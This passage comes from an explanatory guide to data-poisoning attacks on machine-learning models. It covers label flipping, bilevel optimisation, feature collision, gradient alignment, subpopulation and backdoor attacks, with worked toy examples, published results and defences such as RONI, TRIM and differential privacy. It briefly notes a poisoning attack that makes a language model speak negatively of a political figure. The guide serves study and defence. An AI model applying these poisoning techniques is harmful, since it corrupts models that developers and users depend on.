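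Even the definition of a clean label varies. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), which is about proving how a model will behave under attack, uses ε to limit how far an attacker can change a sample's features and ν to limit how far they can change its label. A clean-label attack has ν = 0, and a label-flipping attack has ε = 0. Fendley and colleagues instead require that a human would judge the label correct.

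An attacker could insert "not" into a hotel review that reads "I would recommend this place" and leave its label, "positive", unchanged. This is a clean-label attack under the rule ν = 0, but not under the other definition, because a human reader would now call the review negative.

Fendley and colleagues also propose measuring clean labels by degree, whereas other researchers treat them as a yes-or-no property. Despite its name, their "human label disagreement" formula, as printed, adds 1 for each poisoned sample whose label matches a human's choice, so a high score means a cleaner attack. The score also grows with the number of poisoned samples. A proportion, such as "95 of 100 poisoned samples have the label a human would choose", is easier to compare.

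"Integrity" and "stealthy" also have more than one meaning. Srivastava and colleagues describe an integrity attack as subtle changes that lead to a gradual decline in performance, which Cinà and colleagues would class as an availability violation. Fendley and colleagues found that "stealthiness" could mean either that a poisoned sample is hard to detect or that the attacker poisons only a small fraction of the data. Ten absurd emails in a training set of a million would be stealthy only in the second sense, because anyone who opened one would notice it.

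### How to record an attack

It is better to write down the facts in the following order, and choose a family only when they support it, than to classify by method. Classifying by method is tempting because investigators often discover the method first.

1. Goal: which inputs the attacker wanted the model to get wrong, and which wrong output they wanted. "Emails from one rival, sent to spam" is better than "targeted".
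2. Trigger: whether an input must contain a trigger at test time, and who puts it there. If the attacker has to add one, this is a backdoor attack. If not, it is targeted when the attacker chose particular inputs and untargeted when they wanted worse performance in general.
3. Label control: who assigned the labels, whether the attacker changed any, and whether a person checking the poisoned samples would agree with them.
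4. Knowledge: what the attacker knew about the training data, the model and the future inputs, with a separate entry for each.
5. Stage: where the tampering took place and who ran the training. If the attacker ran it, the case may be model poisoning.

Only the first two entries should determine the family. The others help with choosing a defence or judging how realistic an attack is.

Suppose an investigator finds 300 legitimate emails labelled as spam. If they all came from one law firm, the most likely explanation is a targeted attack on that firm's mail. If they have nothing in common, the attacker may have wanted to make the filter less accurate overall. If they all contain the same strange phrase, the investigator should test for a backdoor by adding the phrase to other emails. If the attacker's goal is still unclear, the investigator can accurately record the attack as "labels flipped,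 goal unknown".

Some attacks are activated by something that ordinary users include in their questions anyway. Fendley and colleagues describe one that makes a language model behave as if it had a hidden instruction to describe Joe Biden negatively. The attacker doesn't need to insert his name, because users already ask about him. By the test-time rule, this is a targeted attack on a topic. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, which tests attacks of the same kind, refers to a "triggered scenario", and the name does count as a trigger if a trigger can be any property of an input. The record should say "activated by a topic that users raise themselves" and note that the literature may classify the attack under either family.

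### One attack under three surveys

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A company retrains its spam filter every week on mail that its staff have sorted. A fraudster who has never seen the filter or its training data sends the company harmless newsletters that all contain the same odd phrase, and the staff correctly mark them as legitimate. After retraining, the filter lets through almost any email with that phrase, so the fraudster puts the phrase in his scam emails.

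| Survey | Classification |
|---|---|
| Cinà and colleagues | Backdoor attack with clean labels, violating integrity |
| Fendley and colleagues | Data poisoning with a fixed trigger, a targeted objective and clean labels |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Backdoor attack, under data injection, but also a clean-label attack, under label manipulation |

Fendley and colleagues would call the objective targeted because the fraudster wants one particular label, "legitimate". Cinà and colleagues would not put the attack in their targeted family, because it needs the phrase at test time. The attack fits two categories in the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, one of them under label manipulation, although the fraudster changed no labels. Tekeste and colleagues could also place it in either of two categories, backdoor poisoning or "targeted or clean-label poisoning", both at the data collection stage.

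This is a backdoor attack under the recording procedure because the fraudster wants scams classified as legitimate and has to add a trigger. The staff assigned the labels correctly. The fraudster knew nothing about the training data, and all he knew about the model was that it was retrained weekly, but he knew the future inputs because he would write them himself. He tampered with the data during collection, and the company ran the training.

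Now suppose the fraudster drops the odd phrase and writes newsletters that closely resemble one scam email he plans to send. The filter learns to accept that email and otherwise works as before. Cinà and colleagues would now put the attack in the targeted family. Fendley and colleagues would still call the objective targeted and would change only the trigger entry, to an identity trigger. Srivastava and colleagues list "targeted poisoning" under label manipulation, so the attack would move there from data injection, even though the fraudster still sends new emails and the staff still label them.

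## Recognising untargeted attacks

The fraudster in the last example wanted the filter to accept particular emails. An untargeted attacker doesn't mind which inputs the model gets wrong.

Six numbers are enough to show how this works. Suppose class A has training samples at 0, 1 and 2, and class B at 8, 9 and 10. The classifier calculates the mean of each class and assigns a new value to the nearer one. The means are 1 and 9, so the boundary is at 5 and the classifier gets all six samples right. An attacker then adds two samples at 20, labelled A. The mean of class A becomes

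(0 + 1 + 2 + 20 + 20) ÷ 5 = 8.6

and the boundary moves to (8.6 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.8. The genuine B sample at 8 now falls on A's side. If the classifier used medians instead, A's centre would move only from 1 to 2 and the boundary from 5 to 5.5, and the classifier would still get the sample at 8 right.

Medians can also fail. With a third added sample at 20, half of class A is poisoned, its median rises to 11, and the classifier assigns all the genuine A samples to B.

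### Label flipping

Label flipping is the simplest method. With two classes, the attacker swaps one label for the other without changing the sample itself. With more than two, the attacker can pick a wrong label at random. This requires no knowledge of the model, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that degrading a model this way may require a large percentage of poisoned samples.

The six-number example shows why label flipping can be weak. The classifier still puts every sample in its true class, whichever two of the six labels the attacker flips. The two samples at 20 did more harm because the attacker could also choose where to put them.

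An attacker can do better by choosing carefully which labels to flip, but the best choice is hard to find. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 samples out of 100, and comparing them all would mean retraining the model for each one. Cinà and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Attackers therefore use approximations.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* measured the effect of random flips on two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The researchers trained three kinds of model on 8,000 images from each set and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at each poisoning rate.

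| Images and model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

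The first two models, which separate the classes with straight boundaries, degraded most. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, which probably dilutes the wrong labels. The small differences in the table mean little because the researchers used a single random seed. For instance, the random forest classified just ten more Fashion-MNIST test images correctly at 20% than at 5%.

### The two-level optimisation problem

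An attacker who can also choose what the samples contain has many more options. Researchers usually treat the search for the most harmful ones as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

choose D_p to maximise L_val(V, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L_train(D ∪ D_p, θ)

The symbols mean:

- D: the genuine training samples;
- D_p: the poisoned samples, which must stay within limits such as the valid range of pixel values;
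- D ∪ D_p: the two sets together, on which the victim trains;
- θ: the model's parameters, and θ*, the values that training arrives at;
- L_train: the training loss, which the victim minimises;
- V: a validation set of clean samples, standing in for the inputs the model will meet later;
- L_val: the loss on V, which the attacker maximises.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats untargeted poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower chooses the best response. The attacker leads by choosing the poisoned data, and the victim follows by training on it.

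In the six-number example, D_p is the pair of samples at 20 and θ* is the pair of class means, 8.6 and 9. To improve the attack, the attacker needs to know how θ* will change when a poisoned sample changes. Here the attacker can work this out without retraining anything. Each added sample is one of five in class A, so moving one from 20 to 21 raises A's mean by 0.2 and the boundary by 0.1.

Support vector machines and linear regression allow a similar shortcut. Their training loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), and its slope is zero at the minimum. If a poisoned sample changes slightly, the parameters must shift to keep the slope at zero. This condition gives linear equations that the attacker can solve for the shift. The attacker moves the sample slightly in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, and repeats. The validation loss isn't convex, so the search may stop at a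 sample that is harmful but not the worst possible.

Deep networks don't have a convex training loss, and their size makes the equations impractical because the equations use a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. A linear model of a 28 × 28 pixel image has 785 parameters, so its table has about 616,000 entries. The table for a network with a million parameters would have a trillion entries.

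*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) presents an approximation that traces the effect of the poisoned samples back through the steps of training instead of solving for the end point. This drastically reduces the computation needed, according to Cinà and colleagues, but it assumes that the loss is smooth enough to trace. Other researchers train a second network to generate the poisoned samples, which is faster than optimising them one at a time.

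### Measured effects on simpler models

The experiments in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* used MNIST digits in pairs: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0. For each pair, the researchers trained a linear support vector machine, which draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, on 100 images. In their example runs, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The poisoning rate was

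1 ÷ 101 = 0.0099, or about 1%

The search started from a real digit with a flipped label and gradually altered the image. The final image did far more damage than flipping the label alone. But one image in 100 has a large influence on the model, the attacker could see the training data, and the error varied considerably between runs. The result doesn't show that poisoning 1% of a large dataset would do the same harm.

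In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They took 1,400 records from each of three datasets, covering medical doses, loans and house prices, and split them equally between training, validation and testing. Poisoning rates ran from 4% to 20%. The attacker could choose each poisoned sample's value as well as its features, which made the attack stronger.

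In the worst case, the mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between predictions and true values) rose to 155.7 times its normal level. The typical error, measured as the square root of that average, was about 12.5 times as large. The attack took between five and seven minutes on the house-price data.

The medical dataset covers patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. For LASSO, a common form of linear regression, 20% poisoning changed the predicted dose by a median of 139%, and by at least 359% for a tenth of patients. (The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles.) At 8% poisoning, predictions for half the patients still changed by about 75%. No patient received these doses, but the experiment shows that a regression model can become dangerous at poisoning rates well below 20%.

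Jagielski and colleagues also designed poisoned samples using a substitute dataset instead of the victim's own, and in most cases these did about as much damage as samples designed on the real data. The attacks worked less well on the loan data, which didn't fit a straight line closely even before poisoning.

### Deep networks are harder to degrade

On present evidence, deep networks seem hard to degrade at realistic poisoning rates. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues called the search for a practical attack of this kind "still open" and said it was unclear whether such an attack could do serious damage outside the laboratory.

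Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks are highly susceptible to label flipping. They cite an experiment in which networks learned a training set perfectly even though every label was random, and then failed on new data. That isn't good evidence about an attacker who controls 5% of the labels. Zhao and colleagues also point out that large networks can memorise poisoned samples without losing much accuracy on ordinary inputs, which suggests that a few bad labels would do little general harm. They mention attacks on spam filters and malware detectors in which a small share of flipped labels caused serious damage, but don't give the share or the extent of the damage.

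When a large image classifier's accuracy suddenly collapses, a software fault or a change in the incoming data may be a more likely cause than wrong training labels, even if an investigator finds that 1% of those labels are wrong.

### Clean-label versions

Sometimes the attacker can supply samples but not label them. Malware detectors are a typical case, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or another outside method then labels it.

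In the six-number example, an honest labeller would label the two samples at 20 as B, because they lie beyond the other B samples. B's mean would rise to 13.4 and the boundary to 7.2, and the classifier would still get all six original samples right. If the attacker moved the two samples to 30, the boundary would rise to 9.2, and the classifier would misclassify the samples at 8 and 9. Correct labels therefore limit the attacker but don't prevent the attack. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes worked in much the same way, with emails that were extreme but correctly labelled.

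Clean-label availability attacks on deep networks make faint changes to many training images. In one attack, the attacker adds noise produced by a generative model. In another, the attacker adjusts each image so that training on it moves the model's parameters in a harmful direction.

Cinà and colleagues object that these attacks require control of a large share of the training set. Companies often collect data from thousands of websites or contributors, and few attackers could alter most of it. The attack is more plausible when one party supplies nearly all the data, as a photographer might after applying protective poisoning to a whole archive. The first thing to check in a reported clean-label availability attack on a deep network is therefore how much of the data the suspect could have altered.

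### What accuracy figures reveal

Routine monitoring usually exposes an untargeted attack. Vassilev and colleagues list accuracy, precision, recall, F1 score and area under the curve as metrics to watch. For a spam filter, precision is the share of messages it marks as spam that really are spam, and recall is the share of all spam that it catches. F1 combines the two.

Comparing accuracy with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, can show how widely the damage has spread. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports that accuracy fell by 7.05 points and macro-F1 by 7.16 for logistic regression on MNIST at 20% poisoning. The researchers took such similar drops as a sign of broad damage, not damage to a few classes. If one class had collapsed while the others held steady, a targeted attack on that class would be worth considering.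 However, one-sided errors don't prove that an attack is targeted, since the untargeted dictionary attack mostly made the victim lose legitimate mail.

These comparisons need a clean test set. If the attacker has also flipped 10% of the test labels, a perfect model will score only 90%, and the score alone won't show whether the fault is in the model or the labels. A better check is to retrain the model on older, trusted data and test both versions on the same clean samples. If accuracy recovers, the newer data is probably the cause, although that doesn't show that anyone corrupted it deliberately.

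Some general damage has little or no effect on accuracy. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks that leave a model's results on clean inputs almost unchanged but make it easier to fool with altered ones. Sponge poisoning, which slows a model down, is also easy to miss if the operator only counts errors. These attacks have no trigger and no chosen inputs, so they fit the untargeted family better than the other two, but an investigator has to measure more than accuracy to find them.

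Even when accuracy reveals the attack, it does so only after the victim has paid for the training, and for a large model that cost may be most of the harm.

### Removing poisoned samples

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious samples before training. Some methods look for outliers or unusual clusters, and others look for labels that don't fit their samples. Nelson and colleagues proposed training the model with and without each sample, and rejecting the sample if including it lowers accuracy. This method is known as RONI, which Vassilev and colleagues expand as "Region of Non-Interest". Jagielski and colleagues expand it as "Reject On Negative Impact", which describes the method better.

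RONI works well against the dictionary attack because a single email containing a whole dictionary has a noticeable effect. But it can miss samples that do harm only in combination. Suppose a defender tests each of the two samples at 20 separately against the six genuine ones. Either sample alone moves the boundary to 7.375, which causes no errors, so both pass, but together they move it to 8.8. RONI is also slow, since checking 8,000 samples this way takes at least 8,000 training runs.

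Huber regression and RANSAC, two older statistical methods for handling outliers, were built for accidental noise, so they can miss poisoned samples that an attacker has chosen to resemble genuine ones. Huber regression reduces the influence of points far from the fitted line, while RANSAC fits a model to random subsets and rejects points that don't match it. In one test on house prices, the attack multiplied the mean squared error by about 60, and the error was 3.28 times worse with Huber regression than with no defence. RANSAC and RONI also did worse than no defence in some tests.

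### Training that limits the damage

Robust training keeps the suspicious data but reduces its influence. Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, which uses a trimmed loss that leaves out the samples the model fits worst. If the defender expects n genuine samples, TRIM first fits the model to n samples picked at random. It then finds the n samples the model fits best, refits to those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. Some poisoned samples may remain, but only those close enough to the genuine pattern to do little harm.

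The same procedure can estimate the centre of class A, whose samples are now 0, 1, 2, 20 and 20. Suppose the defender expects three genuine samples and randomly starts with 0, 1 and 20. Their mean is 7, and the three samples nearest to 7 are 0, 1 and 2. Their mean is 1, which puts the boundary back at 5. But if the random start is 2, 20 and 20, the mean is 14, the three nearest samples are the same three, and the procedure stops there. The classifier would then get every genuine A sample wrong, which is worse than having no defence. Trying several starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss would avoid this.

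In most of the regression experiments, TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of the unpoisoned level. Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Let α be the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of genuine ones. For ordinary regression, the error on at least a share 1 − α of the genuine samples is no more than

1 + α ÷ (1 − α)

times the error of the model trained on clean data. When α is 0.2, which is a poisoning rate of about 16.7%, the factor is 1.25. The proof assumes that TRIM finds the best possible subset, and as the bad start shows, it may not.

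TRIM also requires the number of poisoned samples, which a real defender rarely knows. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with assumed poisoning levels from 0% to 10%. An estimate that was too low left some poisoned samples in the data, while one that was too high made TRIM discard genuine samples, which could remove real patterns. Both errors made predictions worse.

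Another form of robust training splits the data into separate groups, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Suppose 11 models would vote 9 to 2 for the right answer. Three poisoned samples can corrupt at most three of those models, so the right answer would still win by at least 6 to 5. A fourth poisoned sample in another group could change the result. Even when there is no attack, each model will usually be less accurate because it learns from only an eleventh of the data.

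## Recognising targeted attacks

Falling test scores usually expose an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack hardly changes them. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid out of a customer's inbox needs the spam filter to make only one mistake. Even if the bid were among 10,000 test emails, which is unlikely, that mistake would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) reports 1,099 attacks on a classifier of dogs and fish, each targeting a different test image. The classifier's accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most. Defences such as RONI, which look for a fall in accuracy, therefore have almost nothing to detect.

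### Why researchers concentrate on clean labels

An attacker who controls the labels can simply add a copy of the target with the wrong label to the training data. A model that fits this data closely will then give the target the same wrong label. This attack leaves researchers little to study, and anyone who checks the added sample can see that its label is wrong.

Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out but need less access. An attacker can post an altered image on a website, wait for a crawler to collect it, and let an honest reviewer label it. But the attacker has to know the target in advance, because there is no trigger to add to other inputs later.

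### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues make a poisoned image out of two others. The target, t, is the image that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The base, b, comes from the class in which the attacker wants the model to put the target. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer uses these to choose a class. The attacker looks for an image that people would take for the base but whose features nearly match the target's:

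p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the target, and the second is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the base. The weight β sets how closely the result must resemble the base.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (u, v), and the model's only feature is 100u. The target is (0.1, 5), the base is (0, 0) and β is 1. The attacker then has to minimise

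(100u − 10)² + u² + v²

The answer is v = 0 and u = 1,000 ÷ 10,001, so the poisoned sample is about (0.1, 0). It is 0.1 from the base and 5 from the target, so an honest labeller would give it the base's label. But its feature is 9.999, almost the same as the target's 10.

Suppose the other members of the target's class have features of 11 or more. To classify the poisoned sample correctly, the last layer has to put its boundary above 9.999. A boundary halfway to 11, at about 10.5, puts the target in the base's class. Training doesn't correct this because the target isn't in the training set.

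The attacker needs to know the network and its parameters but not the victim's training data. That is realistic when a developer downloads a well-known network and retrains only the last layer. In the dog-and-fish experiment, one poisoned image among 1,801 (0.06%) made the model misclassify the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. The set-up favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say a 100% success rate isn't generally possible.

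The attack is much weaker if the victim retrains the whole network, because the features change too. In the example, training might replace the feature 100u with u + v. The poisoned sample's feature would then be 0.1, close to the base's 0, while the target's would be 5.1. A single poisoned image failed in this way in the researchers' tests on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. When they instead blended a faint copy of the target into 50 different base images, about 60% of attacks made the model classify a bird as a dog.

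A collision in one network may also fail to occur in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this with the convex polytope method, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, so the match no longer has to be exact. For example, if a classifier with a straight boundary puts feature values of 8 and 12 in the base's class, it must put 10 there as well.

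### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's prediction would change if one training sample were missing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents it as a way to find the samples that most affected a particular prediction. Measuring these effects exactly would require retraining the model without each sample in turn.

For example, a model that predicts the mean of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 gives 4. The influence function estimates that removing the 14 would lower the prediction by (14 − 4) ÷ 5 = 2. It would actually fall by 2.5. With thousands of samples, the two figures would be almost the same.

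In general, the effect on the loss for a target t of giving a training sample z slightly more weight is

−g(t) · H⁻¹g(z)

where g is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss on a sample changes with each parameter, and H is the table of second derivatives that makes optimisation so expensive for deep networks.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), by Koh and Liang, uses this estimate to build an attack. The attacker repeatedly makes small changes to a training image in the direction that most increases the loss on the target. On a dog-and-fish task, altering two training images changed the model's prediction for 77% of 591 test images, and altering ten changed it for all but one. The attack targeted each test image separately, with its own altered training set.

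*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) lists this method among those that assume the attacker has full knowledge of the training set, the architecture and the parameters. In the paper's test against a face classifier in which only the last layer was trainable, the method took 5.4 hours on average, while a rougher method that ignores H took about 40 seconds but did less damage.

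### Gradient alignment

During training, the model's parameters change in small steps that follow the gradient of the loss. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, alter training images so that the steps the model takes to learn them also teach it the wrong label for the target. They measure how well the two directions agree:

B = 1 − (a · c) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖c‖)

Here a is the gradient for the target with the wrong label, and c is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their correct labels. B is 0 if a and c point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. If a is (3, 4) and c is (4, 3), B is 1 − 24 ÷ 25 = 0.04, so a and c point almost the same way. The attacker changes the pixels of the poisoned images, within a fixed limit, to make B as small as possible.

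This is a gray-box attack. The attacker knows the victim's architecture and has a trained model of the same kind, but doesn't know the victim's starting parameters, the order of the training images or how the victim will crop and flip them. The attacker doesn't need the rest of the training data.

Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded 90% of the time against a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and each pixel value changed by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time under the same conditions. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, their attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images (more than 500) poisoned and changes of at most 8. They also uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose models they couldn't inspect, and the resulting model ranked the attacker's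 label first in one run out of five.

### How well the success rates hold up

The success rates of these attacks were hard to compare because researchers had tested them under very different conditions. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated the experiments and changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting. When the victim used a more common training algorithm and randomly cropped and flipped the images, the rate fell to 51%. Mirroring the target image in the original setting reduced it to 7%.

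In the toy example, a small change to the target can make the attack fail. If the target arrives as (0.2, 5) instead of (0.1, 5), its feature is 20, and the boundary at 10.5 puts it in the right class.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some supposedly clean-label images were visibly damaged, including an unrecognisable cat. When they changed the size of the dataset but kept the poisoning rate at 1%, the success rates changed with no consistent trend. An incident report should therefore give the number of poisoned samples and the size of the dataset as well as the poisoning rate.

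The table gives the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10 under common rules, with 1% of the training images poisoned and pixel values changed by at most 8. Bullseye polytope is a later refinement of convex polytope.

| Attack | Last layer retrained, network known to attacker | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
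| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient alignment | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

Geiping and colleagues report somewhat higher figures for gradient alignment on the same test, ranging from 29.67% to 40.67%. The highest figure came from poisoned images designed against three kinds of network at once.

Given these results, a reported attack is plausible if its target is a file that will reach the model unchanged, such as a particular piece of malware, especially if the victim reused a public neural network. An attack targeting a car that a camera will photograph from a new angle is much less plausible.

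### Why some targets are easier than others

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient alignment to attack 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, trying each of the nine wrong classes eight times per image. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of the 900 combinations of image and wrong class, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

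To predict which targets are easy to attack, the researchers train a model on clean data 100 times and record its answer for each image after each of 40 passes through the data. The share of correct answers is the image's "ergodic prediction accuracy". Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a car with a score of 0.9988 (about 3,995 correct answers out of 4,000) and 99% of the time on another car with a score of 0.0275. Clean models nearly always got the second car wrong anyway, which makes the 99% success rate less impressive.

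The model's confidence at the end of training is a poor indicator of how vulnerable an image is. In one comparison, final confidence was 0.9999 for the easier targets and 0.9985 for the harder ones. A developer who checks only the finished model could easily conclude that a vulnerable image is safe.

The new score separates the extremes well, but among 200 randomly chosen planes its correlation with the success of gradient alignment was only −0.144. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it didn't predict success consistently. Xu and colleagues think this is because their models hadn't learned that dataset well enough from only 500 images per class. They also propose a measure that depends on which wrong class the attacker wants. It is the smallest single change to the model's parameters, in the direction of that class, that would produce the mistake. A user needs only a trained model to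 calculate it, not the training data.

### Subpopulation poisoning

Some attackers want the model to fail on a group of inputs, including inputs the attackers have never seen. Jagielski and colleagues call this a subpopulation attack and place it between a targeted attack on one input and an untargeted attack on all inputs. It counts as targeted if the attacker chose the group and tried to preserve the model's behaviour on other inputs.

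The attacker can define the target group by known attributes, such as age and sex, or use a clustering algorithm to find similar samples. They then add samples from the group with a wrong label to the training data. They don't need the victim's training data or parameters, but they do need similar data of their own, and knowing the architecture helps. In a test on CIFAR-10 where the attacker used a different network to find the groups, the error rate on the worst-affected groups rose by only about 16 percentage points.

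In a model with a vulnerable architecture, 126 mislabelled images, or 0.5% of the training set, raised the error rate on one group by about 74 percentage points. This was the largest increase among 100 groups, so an attack on a particular group may have a smaller effect. If the affected group made up 1% of the test set, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.74 points. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal the damage, provided the developer's groups resemble the attacker's.

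Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners are always vulnerable to this attack. Their theorem covers two-class learners whose predictions for each group depend only on the training samples in that group. For n samples from a population with k groups, there is always an attack that uses at most n ÷ k poisoned samples and leaves the learner with less than a 50% chance of returning the model it would have learned from clean data.

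If 10,000 samples are divided into 100 groups, at least one group has 100 samples or fewer. Suppose all the genuine samples in that group are labelled "legitimate" and the attacker adds an equal number labelled "spam". The group's labels are then evenly split, and the learner cannot distinguish the genuine half from the poisoned half.

The attack needs fewer poisoned samples when the smallest group is smaller. If that group makes up a share w of the population and there are n samples, fewer than 2wn poisoned samples are enough with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−wn/2). For 10,000 samples and a group of 0.1%, that is fewer than 20 poisoned samples, with a probability of at least 99.3%.

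The theorem does not rule out every defence. It assumes that a model judges each group in isolation, which real models may not do, and in the experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero even when the attacker added twice as many samples as the group contained. The theorem also applies only to automatic defences. A person who knows the correct labels can break the tie, as can a carefully labelled validation set that covers the group.

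TRIM gave mixed results here. On one group of faces, errors rose by 48 points without TRIM and fell by 2 points with it. On another, they rose by 24 points without it and 26 points with it. TRIM discards samples that fit badly, and these can be the genuine ones once the attacker's samples dominate a group.

### Which defences help

Filtering out suspicious samples doesn't work well against gradient alignment. Geiping and colleagues found that the features of their poisoned images were distributed like those of clean ones, so filters did little better than guessing.

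Differential privacy limits how much any one training sample can affect the finished model, usually by capping each sample's gradient and adding random noise. It exists to protect the people in the data, but it limits the effect of poisoned samples in the same way. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection.

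If ε is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misclassifying the target, one poisoned sample can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most about 2.7%. For 50 samples, the calculated limit is 148%, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The guarantee is therefore useful against an attack that needs one sample but not against one that needs hundreds.

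Noise can still weaken a larger attack in practice, but it also makes the model less accurate. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20% in validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 to push the attack's success rate below 15%. Newer training methods may have reduced this loss, but part of it is hard to avoid, because limiting the influence of unusual poisoned samples also makes it harder to learn from unusual genuine ones. Few developers would accept such a loss to prevent one mistake, unless that mistake could be very serious.

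Access control, which restricts who can change the stored data and labels, takes fewer resources and doesn't reduce accuracy. It prevents the easiest attack, adding the target with a wrong label, and forces an outsider to use a clean-label method that may well fail. But it can't stop someone from posting poisoned images on a website that the developer's crawler visits.

Provenance records show where each sample came from, when it arrived and who labelled it. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show whether anyone has altered the file since it arrived. Neither reveals whether a correctly labelled image was already poisoned on arrival. The records are most useful after a model makes a suspicious mistake, when an investigator can use influence functions to find the training samples that contributed most to the mistake and then check whether they share a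 source.

An investigator who suspects that a data source caused a model's mistake can retrain the model with and without that source. Each version needs more than one training run, because the same poisoned data may succeed in some runs and fail in others. If the mistake appears repeatedly with the source and never without it, the source is the likely cause.

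## Recognising backdoor attacks

A backdoor attacker teaches the model to respond to a trigger and can later add that trigger to any input, whereas a targeted attacker has to choose the target before training.

### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in an email and marks the email as spam if the total is above zero. "Prize" has a weight of 3. An attacker adds emails containing both "prize" and "zephyr" to the training set, labelled "legitimate". Lowering the weight of "prize" would make the filter fit these emails, but the filter would then miss genuine spam. Giving "zephyr" a weight of −5 makes the filter fit them without changing how it classifies the other training emails, because none of those contain the word. The attacker's emails then score 3 − 5 = −2. Any future spam that scores less than 5 will also get through if the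 attacker adds "zephyr" to it.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) produced the same effect in neural networks that classify images. They started with a network that read 99.5% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, where the genuine images are always dark. They added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, changed the copies' labels and retrained the network on the enlarged set.

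They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images, while the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the attacker wanted the network to read each digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the error rate on clean images fell slightly, from 0.50% to 0.48%. The network's first layer had developed filters that appeared to detect only the trigger.

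The second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers added the trigger to images of stop signs and labelled those images as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
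|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
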